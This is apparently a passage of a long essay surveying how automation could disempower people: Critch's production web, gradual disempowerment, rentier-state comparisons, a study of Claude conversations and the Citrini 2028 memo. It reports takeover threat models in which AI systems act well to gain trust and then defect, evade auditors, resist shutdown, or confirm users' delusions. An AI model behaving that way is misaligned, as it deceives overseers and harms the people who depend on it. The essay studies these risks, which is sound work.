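After 20 rounds, the firm that gives away 10% is only about 12% as large as the firm that gives nothing. This supports the pessimists' argument that even modest generosity, repeated often enough, leaves a firm far behind. But the people the generous firm supports are disempowered only in relative terms. They do very well, receiving 17 robots in the first round and about 37,000 in the twentieth.

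The firm that makes a fixed gift ends at 85% of its rival's size and never falls below that. The gift slows its growth in the early rounds but has almost no effect later. So if people need only a fixed amount of food, housing and energy, a growing economy can support them with a small and shrinking share of its output. The danger is greatest at the start, because a firm that had only 15 robots and gave away 10 a round would never grow.

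Falling behind hurts the generous firms only if everyone wants the same limited resources. While ore is plentiful, a small firm loses nothing when its rival grows. Once the rival has claimed most of the ore, it can outbid the small firm for the rest, much as the machines outbid Stross's settlers for silicon. Growth in the model doesn't need customers, which answers the objection about them, but it doesn't follow that people starve.

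### Owners, laws and taxes

The model assumes that nobody takes robots out of the loop to enjoy them, but Alexander doubted that real owners would behave this way. The first companies had to sell to people, the next ones sold to those companies, and so on, so every company should ultimately serve human demand. People should also be the final shareholders, because a person must have invested in the first company. A rich person could pay for a closed loop, but Alexander couldn't see why anyone would want to.

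Alexander thought it could still happen by accident if a hundred layers of companies stood between a mine and any human buyer, and each layer slightly misjudged what the next one needed. If each layer preserved 99% of the original purpose, only about 37% would be left after a hundred. He also mentioned two pricing programs that reacted to each other and pushed the price of a book about fly genetics above $20 million, though setting prices is much simpler than running companies that build mines.

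Owners might also have a reason to reinvest everything. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which robotics companies that fear their governments build more robots than customers want, because the robots can defend the companies. An owner in this position may intend to spend the profits later but never feel safe enough to start.

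The model also assumes that the law lets such firms own mines and keep whatever they dig up. Moravec noted that companies can own property and make contracts but have no right to life, so a government can dissolve them. This power is useful only as long as the government can enforce it against companies that may have their own security robots.

Taxes would change the result. If every firm had to give people 10% of its new robots, all would grow by 50% a round and none would fall behind. A firm loses ground only to rivals that are taxed less, so governments would have to agree on a minimum tax, or at least control the places where the ore is. Mines are easier to tax than software because they can't move abroad, but companies could look for ore in another country or on an asteroid.

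### Is an economy without consumers a bubble?

Some writers think the economy would still need human consumers. *The Autofac Era*, an essay named after Dick's story, predicts a period in which AI does most of the work but has no desires, not even to keep running. People would therefore be the only source of demand, and states would pay them a basic income to keep the consumer economy going. When a reader brought up Alexander's battery company, the author replied that automating consumption would remove the reason for doing anything. The author added that parts of an economy that serve only themselves have collapsed before, "and we call it a bubble", but left open whether an economy that became one enormous bubble could sustain itself.

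A bubble bursts when investors who hoped to resell at a higher price can't find buyers. The robots in the model don't depend on resale, because each one digs 5 tonnes of ore whatever the firm's shares are worth. The bubble argument is stronger for the early stages, when the loop is half-built and construction depends on loans from people who expect to spend the returns one day, so it stops if they lose confidence.

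Other readers denied that the economy needs ordinary people's spending, even if humans still own everything. If the poor have no money, factories can make palaces and rockets for the rich instead of cars and drink for everyone else. One reader added that alliances of money, political power and AI would pursue expansion, control and arms races, which would create plenty of demand.

These replies are right that an economy needs someone or something with goals, and that this doesn't have to be the general public. The essay's argument also applies only while people are the only ones who want things, and the essay predicts that AI with its own motivation will arrive after another five to ten years.

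### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, described how a closed economy could grow out of companies that begin by pleasing their customers. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) gives several versions of the story. In the basic version, technology firms sell software that helps managers make decisions. The software soon does most of the managing, and companies that use it less begin to fall behind.

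Critch imagines a "production web" of mostly automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities that trade with one another and with factories that can build almost anything. Together they are self-sufficient, and their last human workers leave with generous retirement packages.

People like the results at first, because goods become very cheap. The companies switch to digital currencies that auditors can't follow. Lawyers struggle to make a case against them because competition law focuses on harm to consumers, and consumers are doing well. Even company directors can't tell whether the machines are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time people agree that the companies are dangerous, everyone depends on them for basic needs, and their facilities are too well defended to shut down. The companies no longer have to please anyone, and they gradually use up the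 farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need. This sequence addresses Alexander's historical doubt, since the companies start out serving people and stop only when they no longer need to.

Critch then varies which actors do what. In one variation, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. A much faster version takes little more than a year. Decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) build free houses, reaching 100,000 a day by the end of the first year, and give homeowners cars and yachts to discourage them from supporting regulation. In the second year, factories that build more factories begin to cover the Earth.

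All the versions end the same way, which is why Critch calls the pattern a robust agent-agnostic process. "Agent-agnostic" means it doesn't matter who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Different people can lead at different times. Someone who wants to keep a friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's plan than to persuade the friend alone.

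Competition plays the same part in the production web. A company that refuses to automate loses business to those that do, and if one bank refuses, companies use another. Stopping or reforming a single company therefore does very little to slow automation. Critch thinks this makes it possible to predict that machines will replace people, even without knowing which jobs will go first.

The story is less clear about why the owners lose out. A company whose machines do what its shareholders want should keep paying them, however fast it grows. Critch writes that the companies' real objectives are opaque networks, trained on what worked in business during the early boom. That looks like an ordinary alignment failure in many companies at once, and solving alignment for each company might prevent most of it.

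Competition could make the failure worse, though. A board may stop reviewing its automated manager's decisions to keep up with faster rivals, even if it would prefer that every board kept reviewing, and small errors then go uncorrected. But even a roughly aligned manager program would warn the board where this was heading, and could also warn governments, which already restrict companies over much smaller dangers. The production web is therefore most plausible if alignment is poor or if governments are too divided to act on a clear warning.

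### When robots become the customers

Critch and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman give a more political version in their 2025 taxonomy of ways AI could lead to the death of nearly everyone. They offer their scenarios as possibilities to avoid, not predictions. In this one, language models handle most business correspondence by 2026, and humanoid robots become common from 2027. People make friends with the robots, which are patient and keep secrets. Many robots argue for their own rights, because people have trained or asked them to. Some countries grant these rights, and a few ban the ownership of intelligent robots as a form of slavery.

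In 2030, robots join the workforce as legal persons. They pledge their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to their creators. They soon become the main producers and consumers, buying from one another. Share prices rise in industries that serve machines, and they no longer track human prosperity. Robot voters also outnumber human voters. In more and more regions, landowners find solar panels more profitable than crops. Farming eventually ends, and within a few years most of the remaining people have starved.

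Moravec thought that nobody would have a reason to give robots the vote, and his whole pension system depended on that. Critch and Tsimerman suggest compassion as a reason, and in their story this human value helps bring about the end of humanity. They explain less convincingly why robots trained to be good company would let their friends starve. They also classify the deaths as unintentional, although machines in the story deliberately kill human protesters as pests.

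### What might stop the process

Critch suggests two kinds of remedy and thinks both are probably necessary. Developers could ensure that every AI system strongly prefers not to marginalise people. Governments and companies could also reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and set up more cooperative ways of dealing with one another, though he admits that nobody has worked out what level would be tolerable. The tax in the model is an example of the second remedy, since it binds every firm equally and removes the advantage of giving nothing.

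In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (October 2024), Critch gives a 50% chance that people gradually cede control of the Earth to AI and die out as a result, on top of a 35% chance that an early AGI system escapes control and causes extinction. These are personal judgements, not results from a model. He calls the gradual process "industrial dehumanization" and thinks it would continue even if AI systems were perfectly obedient, because some of the people giving the orders wouldn't mind if machines replaced humanity. He guesses from conversations with hundreds of colleagues that 1% to 10% of AI developers feel this way.

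Critch's remedy is for countries to protect industries that serve people rather than machines, such as healthcare, farming, education and entertainment. Companies in these industries profit only while people are alive and able to pay, so they would lobby for policies that keep people alive. Humanity would become a special interest group backed by rich and powerful industries. Critch himself has chosen to work on healthcare.

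A commenter on *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* couldn't see how encouraging these industries would work in practice. They also thought that technology advanced enough to run an economy without people would make killing everyone so easy that a deliberate or accidental catastrophe would come first.

The plan would be hard to carry out, because hospitals can't treat patients who have no income, and health companies have a reason to switch to supplying machines if they can earn more that way. It would therefore need something like Moravec's pensions to give people money to spend. It would also need to start early, while health companies and farms still make up a large part of the economy and politicians have reason to listen to them.

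## Gradual disempowerment: people lose influence without a takeover

Critch's production web harms people through companies. Gradual disempowerment is a broader idea, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and government together as machines replace them in one role after another, even if no machine seizes power.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described an early version of this idea in *What failure looks like* (2019). Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign can test which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but Bob has no quick way to test whether electing Alice would lead to the society he wants. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so Christiano expects society to become very good at reaching measurable goals that only stand in for what people want. Police who have to reduce complaints might suppress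 them and hide their failures. Investors might own ever more profitable companies while their advisers trick them into thinking their money is changing the world.

For a while people notice such problems and choose better measures. Then choosing measures becomes too complicated for them, and they hand the job to machines that pursue yet another measurable goal. People do get richer for some time, so even well-informed people disagree about whether anything has gone wrong. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". He also describes a more violent ending, in which some AI systems seek influence for its own sake. They behave well while this earns them more responsibility, and stop behaving well when a war or a cyberattack leaves people unable to recover.

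Christiano's essay assumes that people fail to build AI that tries to do what they want. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence even if every AI system does what its operator asks.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues published their argument in January 2025, and a version titled *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* appeared that July at ICML, a machine learning conference. The argument starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states currently serve people fairly well, partly because people deliberately keep them that way, for example by voting, and partly because these systems can't run without workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.

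AI that does the same jobs better or more cheaply removes the need for people, which weakens both kinds of influence. It can also pursue the harmful things that a system already rewards, such as addictive products, more effectively than people do. Problems in one system then spread to the others. If all the systems drift in the same direction, people may become unable to command resources or affect what happens, and in the worst case unable to feed themselves.

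Readers might object to the starting claim, since economies have supported slavery and states have committed genocide. Kulveit and colleagues accept this, and claim only that institutions satisfy human preferences to some degree. That is enough for their argument, as long as institutions that didn't depend on people would treat them worse.

### The economy

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left the rest to people. A calculator does arithmetic, but a person has to decide what to calculate. AI may take over that decision as well, which would leave displaced workers with no other work to move into.

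Employers also have legal reasons to prefer machines. An employer who hires a person must pay at least the minimum wage, follow safety rules and make social security contributions, but has few equivalent obligations when using AI. The expectation of automation can also speed it up. A student who thinks AI will do accounting in ten years has little reason to spend five years learning it, and firms have little reason to train her. Fewer skilled people are then available to compete with AI when it can do the work.

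Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise while machines take over the first tasks, then collapse before machines can do all of them. A decade of rising pay would therefore be poor evidence that workers are safe. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that owning capital would protect people for long, and point to the English landowners who lost power to industrialists.

### Culture

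In the argument about culture, ideas and customs compete as they spread from person to person. Some, such as recipes and money, help the people who adopt them, while others exploit human weaknesses. But an idea that ruined its followers usually disappeared with them, which limited how harmful a culture could become.

AI systems that write, recommend and read could remove this limit, because an ideology could then survive even if it destroyed the people who held it. Ideas that are easy for machines to understand and pass on would also have an advantage. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models now behave similarly after a few lines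 of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and it spread largely because people found it fascinating, so it is only weak evidence that machine culture could do without a human audience.

People also have good reasons to let AI into their private lives. Patience and affection are scarce, and AI can supply both at any hour. Societies have been slow to learn to cope with spam and addictive social media, and AI may produce new dangers of this kind faster than people can learn to resist them.

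It is hard to say when a culture has stopped serving people, because culture shapes what they want. Many societies would have found today's Western emphasis on individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible. Kulveit and colleagues reply that researchers can still study how a culture affects people's welfare, though this leaves open who decides what counts as welfare.

### The state

States that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues say this helped turn autocracies such as South Korea and Taiwan into democracies after about two generations. They describe three ways AI could weaken such pressures, involving taxes, the security forces and the law.

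The effect on taxes is easy to calculate. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can raise, as a share of total output:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε describes how strongly the taxable labour base responds to taxation. If ε is 0.5, labour taxes can raise up to 46% of output when workers receive 60% of all income. The maximum falls to just under 10% when workers receive 10%, and to about 1% when they receive 1%. A government that can raise so little from labour needs other sources of revenue, and loses a financial reason to keep its citizens healthy and skilled.

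A government must also avoid angering the families and neighbourhoods that its soldiers and police come from, but machines doing those jobs would have no such ties. Automated surveillance could let a government find and stop a protest before it begins, removing the threat of revolt that restrains even dictators. If AI drafts and interprets the laws, citizens may need AI to understand them.

Kulveit and colleagues expect that under such a government, crime and petty corruption might fall and public services might improve, so citizens might welcome each step toward automation. Governments would also fear falling behind rivals that automate faster.

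### Why one system may not protect people from another

Governments regulate companies, and public opinion restrains governments, but harm can also spread through these connections. For decades, tobacco companies used their money to influence both policy and public attitudes.

Some remedies move the problem elsewhere. Suppose machines take most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone a basic income. The income would cover people's basic needs, but the government could withhold it, and people could no longer pressure the government by withholding taxes. If the government also protected them from manipulative AI by controlling what they see, it would gain power over what they know. Giving voters more direct power would make the state more vulnerable to whoever shapes their opinions.

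The usual defences could fail together, but this reasoning doesn't show that they will. Governments eventually restricted tobacco advertising and smoking in public places, despite opposition from the tobacco companies. But that took decades, and the state still needed the voters, doctors and officials who won those restrictions.

### Lessons from states that live on oil

The essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares a future with AGI to rentier states, such as those that live on oil. Rulers who can sell oil have little need to educate citizens in order to tax them. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies with AGI to similarly lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people. AI could have a stronger effect than oil because it won't run out and could replace the people who staff ministries and armies.

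However, countries with large natural resources have had very different histories. Torvik (2009), in *Why do some resource-abundant countries succeed while others do not?*, reports that they grew more slowly on average over four decades, but finds the variation more interesting: "For every Nigeria or Venezuela there is a Norway or a Botswana." The OECD's *To Benefit from Plenty* attributes Norway's success to policy decisions and institutions that used the oil wisely, and lists Chile, which has huge copper deposits, as another country that escaped the resource curse. Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. Its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen.

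A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that comparing Norway with Congo can't prove that good institutions made the difference, because the two countries differ in too many other ways. Oman and Equatorial Guinea are easier to compare. Both were very poor in the early 1970s, neither was a democracy, and between 1995 and 2014 both received slightly over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that oil-rich autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Oman's record also contradicts Irwin and colleagues, who list it among the oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty.

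The comparison suggests that strong institutions and rulers' fear of an uprising can protect people when a government doesn't need their taxes. Automated security forces would reduce that fear. Democracies could still copy Norway by building reliable institutions before the new revenue arrives. But Norway needs Norwegians to run its hospitals, courts and army, and oil states sell to a world economy in which people do most of the buying. Nobody has seen a country keep its institutions honest when it didn't need people as either workers or customers.

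### Honest advisers and voters with formal power

Some people expect AI to help solve the problem it creates. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, lists this view as an objection in its profile of gradual disempowerment, and says it is very uncertain how likely the scenario is.

In a comment under *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo harms such as social media that manipulates users for clicks. If they could no longer do this, he thought, they would soon lose nearly all control. Christiano agreed that the period of slow decline might look very short to an outsider, though he saw it as the last chance to change course. He also said his median expectation was that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

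Good advice may not be enough to prevent disempowerment if everyone competes. Suppose every finance minister has an honest AI adviser, and all the advisers warn that fully automated governments will stop listening to voters. Each minister also learns that a country will fall behind if it alone delays automation. All of them would prefer that everybody waited, but none wants to wait alone. The advisers solve the problem only if they also help governments reach an agreement and check that others keep it.

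AIs might be very good at helping people cooperate, since honest machines could negotiate and inspect much faster than diplomats. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that represent people's interests while keeping up with the competition. Their pessimism depends on cooperation remaining difficult even when everyone has excellent advice, which they don't show. A delegate on a poor person's budget might still lose to a company's lobbyist, so governments would probably have to give everyone a capable delegate.

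Another objection is that people would still be able to vote. Kulveit and colleagues reply that elected politicians may rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Oversight boards might need other AI systems to check these decisions. Elections would continue, but politicians would understand little of what they were choosing.

Automation could also strengthen elections in one respect. Today a president who loses an election can ask the army to ignore the result, and some soldiers may agree. An army of machines built to obey only the lawful winner would not comply. This protection would depend on who can change the machines' instructions and whether citizens could find out about a change in time.

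### Would people put up with it?

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argued in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) that gradual scenarios leave out most of what societies do. He says the feedback loops in these scenarios only make matters worse, and that people appear as onlookers who slide towards disaster without seriously resisting.

Workers have often resisted technology that threatened their jobs. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Screenwriters in the United States fought for rules on the use of AI in 2023. Jedlička notes that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may be better at organising than earlier ones. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs depend on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost theirs to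 it. The European Union, China and the United States would also follow different paths because they have different institutions for absorbing such a shock.

His term "social singularity" means a sudden break in society that people cause by expecting advanced AI, perhaps before it arrives. A bank can fail in a similar way, when customers withdraw their money because they believe it will fail. A prediction about AI can also turn out false because it frightens enough people into stopping the technology.

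Jedlička is right that the process would probably not be smooth, but he acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that governments may suppress a revolt and come out stronger. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, so resistance has its best chance early, while AI still can't do most jobs. Christiano also allows for popular movements and for countries that slow down, but he expects the movements to lack clear aims and the countries to fall behind. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether people would resist early enough, and in enough countries, to succeed.

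### Governments that only deal with emergencies

In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (March 2026), Sahoo argues that governments might react too late because they neglect slow dangers in favour of visible crises, and that AI systems built to attract attention will worsen this neglect.

In Sahoo's account, each emergency takes money and experts away from long-term work. For example, an economist who forecasts financial risks leaves her ministry because it keeps interrupting her. The ministry's staff can no longer do the job, so it delegates more to AI, and the staff lose still more skill. Eventually nobody in the ministry can tell whether the AI is wrong. Officials also can't update the values that earlier governments built into it, so people in 2050 might live under the moral views of 2026.

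In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls to the point of no return within 15–20 years. Common safeguards, such as procedures for contesting decisions, delay this to 25–35 years but don't prevent it. The simulations show that such a spiral is possible under the model's assumptions, but the dates are much less informative because nobody has measured how quickly a government would lose or regain skill when AGI does most of its work.

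Sahoo recommends deliberate inefficiency, including protected budgets for prevention and a rule that people must debate the most important decisions themselves. He thinks institutions that respond rationally to their incentives would otherwise let human skills disappear. This claim is too strong, because institutions sometimes pay to preserve skills they seldom use. Airlines train pilots in simulators for emergencies that most will never face, partly because regulators require it.

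### Keeping control without controlling AI

Most of these arguments assume that people stay in control only if they can direct the machines. Chin and colleagues question this. They define control as setting and achieving goals, so they think humanity might keep control of what it cares about without controlling AI directly. They add that people can lose control of small things but keep control of more important ones. For example, a family that can't influence how a supermarket chain runs its warehouses can still decide what to have for dinner.

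Chin and colleagues also list what control requires. People must be able to choose and revise their goals. They must be able to see what is happening, decide what to do and act on the decision. They need enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and the parts of the system they rely on must not work against each other.

These conditions make the argument less comforting. The family gets its dinner because the supermarket wants its money, and it can go to another shop if the service is bad. If the family had no income and a machine economy wanted the farmland, the family could no longer get dinner, even if it were still free to choose what to eat. People could do without direct control over AI if the machines were reliably helpful, which depends on alignment, or if people kept strong bargaining power, which gradual disempowerment threatens.

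### What conversations with Claude show

*Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, provides some direct evidence about how AI affects people's judgement, though on a much smaller scale than a whole society. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had co-written the gradual disempowerment paper.

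The study counts a person as disempowered in a situation if they hold false beliefs about it, make value judgements that aren't their own, or act against their values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might wrongly tell them that the land is scrub, push them into caring less about nature than they otherwise would, or draft a letter to the council that doesn't express their view.

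A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated this potential in the rest from none to severe. More than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user regretting that they had sent a message Claude had written.

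| Kind of distortion | Example of severe potential | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only Claude's moral guidance | 0.01% to 0.1% | None detected |
| Actions | The user hands over many personal decisions | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.018% |

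The last column also includes conversations with only moderate potential. It probably understates the harm, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never come back to say so.

These rates are low, but assistants have many users. At 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software. Some users asked Claude to write complete romantic messages, including the emojis, and to tell them how many hours to wait before sending them.

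Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favorably than average. This matters because companies often train assistants on such ratings, and it fits Christiano's worry about goals that are easy to measure. In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, such potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, but a change in who gives feedback could explain it.

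The study bears only indirectly on the argument about society. A person can have accurate beliefs and act on their own values in a country where nobody listens to them, and a chatbot can badly mislead a powerful minister without citizens as a group losing any power. The study suggests one possible connection but didn't test it. People who work with AI may outcompete people who work alone, and if their joint output reflects human values less well, important work will gradually reflect them less well too. The study covered only one company's product, with a main sample from a single week, and didn't measure whether governments or employers have begun to need people less.

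### Measures, rules and taxes

Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop gradual disempowerment. They want to start by measuring it. Statisticians could report AI's share of output separately from the shares of labour and capital, and record how many major company decisions AI makes and how much it spends without supervision. Others could track how much popular culture people still create, or how complex laws have become.

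Such measures could give early warning, but they could also fail in the way Christiano describes. If a law required people to make 80% of a company's major decisions, the company could pay someone to approve those decisions without reviewing them.

Other proposals would have governments require human oversight of critical decisions and restrict AI's right to own property or trade in markets. The more a company could earn by evading these rules, the harder it would try, and a country that adopted them alone might become poorer and weaker than others. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard such limits mostly as stopgaps, and think that lasting success would require international cooperation and much more research into how to keep a whole society aligned with its people.

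Taxes on AI could pay for redistribution and support human work in important sectors. Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process and that companies already bill by. With a 10% tax, a provider that billed a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents. Cloud companies would check the providers' figures. The revenue would go to the country where people use the AI, so countries without AI companies would also receive some.

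The tax would apply only to final consumers, so that it doesn't discourage investment. Businesses that buy AI services from one another would not pay it, so it would raise very little from a production web whose companies trade mainly among themselves. Irwin and colleagues design it for a period in which people are still the main consumers.

A token tax also wouldn't make a government need its citizens. Like a state funded by oil, a state funded by the tax would have money to spend on its people but less reason to spend it. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the tax before they lose that reason. The rules about who receives the money are just as urgent, because voters can demand them more effectively while the state still depends on their work.

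## Two economic scenarios: a collapse in demand and a world owned by heirs

When machines replace workers, the money that companies used to pay in wages goes to somebody else. Two scenarios from the winter of 2025–26 differ on what happens next. In one, the money stops circulating and the American economy has collapsed by 2028. In the other, the economy booms for a century or more, and a few families and trusts end up owning nearly everything.

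### A memo from June 2028

Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) is written as a memo to investors dated June 2028. Citrini, an investment research firm, developed the idea with the fund manager Alap Shah and published it on 22 February 2026 as a scenario, not a prediction. In the memo, US unemployment has just reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500 share index is 38% below its October 2026 peak.

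The trouble starts with software. A competent programmer with an AI coding agent can now copy the main functions of a business program in weeks. One corporate buyer gets a 30% discount by threatening to do without a supplier. ServiceNow, which sells software to large companies, also charges for each user, so when its customers lay off 15% of their staff, they cancel 15% of their licences. ServiceNow then cuts its own workforce by 15% and spends the savings on AI.

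Other companies with many office workers do the same. Each is trying to survive, but together they shrink their market, because people who lose their jobs buy less. Firms that sell to consumers earn less, so they automate more to protect their profits. Citrini Research calls this a loop "with no natural brake". Ordinary recessions usually have one. For example, when builders have put up too many houses, they stop, interest rates fall, and building eventually becomes profitable again. In the memo, AI keeps getting better and cheaper whatever happens to sales, so companies never have a reason to rehire.

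AI agents on people's phones also take over much of the shopping. They cancel unused subscriptions, look for cheaper insurance every year and order dinner through whichever app charges least. They pay in digital currency to avoid the 2–3% fee on card payments. Shoppers save money, but the agents ruin businesses, such as the delivery company DoorDash, that relied on customers being busy, tired or loyal.

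Many of the people who lose their jobs find worse ones. A product manager who earned $180,000 a year now makes $45,000 driving for Uber, and competition from people like her lowers other drivers' pay. The effect on total spending is large because the best-paid tenth of Americans do more than half of all consumer spending, according to Citrini Research.

The memo calls the result "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the real economy. A cluster of chips in North Dakota does the work of 10,000 office workers in Manhattan, but unlike them it doesn't buy anything.

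### The share prices that fell in February

Linas reports in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis* that 16 million people read the memo on X. After it appeared, the Dow Jones index fell 821 points, DoorDash shares fell 6.6%, and shares in KKR, an investment firm that gets into trouble in the memo, fell 9%. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first market dip partly caused by self-published fiction.

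In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, Krugman compares the market's reaction to the memo with the panic over Orson Welles's 1938 radio play of *The War of the Worlds*, which presented a Martian invasion as live news. He says thousands of Americans panicked because they were already anxious about the Depression and the threat of war. Investors in February 2026 were also uneasy, because the Supreme Court had just ruled President Trump's tariffs illegal, Trump had replaced them with new ones, and many people feared an attack on Iran. The fall in share prices is therefore poor evidence of how plausible investors found the memo.

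Bloch (2026) responded with *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom*, which uses the same format to tell the opposite story. Its memo is dated the same day in June 2028, but unemployment is 3.1% and the market barely reacts.

### Where the lost wages go

One of Citrini Research's examples is a company that used to spend $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Its workers have lost $30 million. Half of that goes to AI suppliers, and the company keeps the other half, which it can pay to shareholders, invest or use to cut prices.

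The same is true of a whole economy. Statisticians can measure output by adding up what households, firms, governments and foreigners buy, and every purchase is income for a seller. The only output without a buyer is unsold stock, and firms soon stop making goods they can't sell. Ghost GDP, taken literally, therefore can't last. It doesn't last in the memo either, where real GDP has shrunk for two quarters in a row by mid-2027.

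Demand can still fall if the people who gain the money spend less of it than the workers did. Suppose the workers spent 90% of their $30 million, and the new recipients spend half. Household spending falls by $12 million, and investment has to rise by $12 million to make up for it. Normally interest rates fall until it does. This can fail if rates are already close to zero, or if firms see no point in building because they are losing customers. In the memo, cloud companies still spend $150–200 billion a quarter on data centres, but investment would have to keep growing as wages fell to make up for the lost household spending.

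Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, describes a rebuttal by Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities. Flight argues that the scenario works only if wages collapse and owners spend none of their profits. He overstates the second condition, since owners only have to spend and invest less than the workers would have spent. But the scenario still assumes a lot, because the shortfall would have to grow for two years without lower interest rates or government borrowing closing it.

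Krugman adds that cheaper services leave everyone else with more money to spend. Streaming wiped out video rental shops within a few years, and he can't think of a case in which this kind of disruption caused an economic crisis. The technology boom of the 1990s caused a recession only when it ended.

Krugman allows an exception for debt. If the people and firms that lose from AI owe a lot of money, they may have to cut their spending by more than the winners increase theirs. Much of the memo is about this. In it, Zendesk, a customer service software company, defaults on a $5 billion loan made on the assumption that its customers would keep renewing. Life insurers have put households' savings into similar loans. Lenders start to worry about the $13 trillion mortgage market, because even careful borrowers expected to keep their salaries for thirty years.

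Krugman sees no evidence that the losers carry that much debt. In the memo, mortgage arrears are still well below their 2008 level when unemployment passes 10%, so bad mortgages can't explain most of the slump. Debt could cause a severe recession, but the recession wouldn't necessarily be permanent, because after borrowers default and lenders take their losses, the owners of the machines still have money.

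Flight also thinks the price of computing would slow the loop. Replacing office workers on this scale would take far more computing power than companies use now, and the extra demand would push up the price until people were cheaper for some tasks. How much this slows the loop depends on how fast manufacturers can build chips and power stations. If supply keeps up, computing gets cheaper despite the demand, as it does in the memo.

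Workers can also lose out in a milder way, as they did in Britain in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, when output per person rose while wages stagnated. The economist Robert Allen named this the Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, and thinks the United States and Britain entered another one in the early 1970s. Owners' spending and investment can keep an economy growing through such a period.

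Even without a crash, production would follow the wishes of the owners of computing power more than those of former office workers. The accounting argument is a good reply to the forecast of a collapse, but it doesn't address this loss of influence. A tax could address both problems, because it would move money to people who spend more of it. Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026) reports that Shah wants governments to consider taxing windfall gains from AI.

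### How the memo's first dates turned out

In its memo, Citrini Research imagined the Nasdaq share index above 30,000 by October 2026. The real index peaked that month at around 27,600. That figure is inferred from *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (The Next Web, November 2026), which put the index at 24,315 on 5 November, about 12% below its record. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, November 2026) linked the fall to doubts about financing, the returns on AI spending and the pace of data centre construction. In the memo, by contrast, AI suppliers keep thriving while laid-off workers stop spending.

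Flight cites data from the recruitment site Indeed showing that advertisements for software engineers rose 11% in the year to early 2026. This can't refute the memo, because the memo puts the sharp fall in such advertisements later, in November and December 2026.

The bond market gives the memo some support. In Citrini Research's scenario, the interest rate on ten-year government bonds falls from 4.3% to 3.2% in four months as investors start to expect weaker spending. OMFIF's *MIT economists surprised by bond market reaction to AI* (2026) reports that real bond yields fell, and stayed lower, after each major AI release between 2023 and 2025. The economists were surprised because faster growth should normally raise yields. Investors may have expected weaker spending, or they may have expected richer owners to save more, which would lower yields without a slump.

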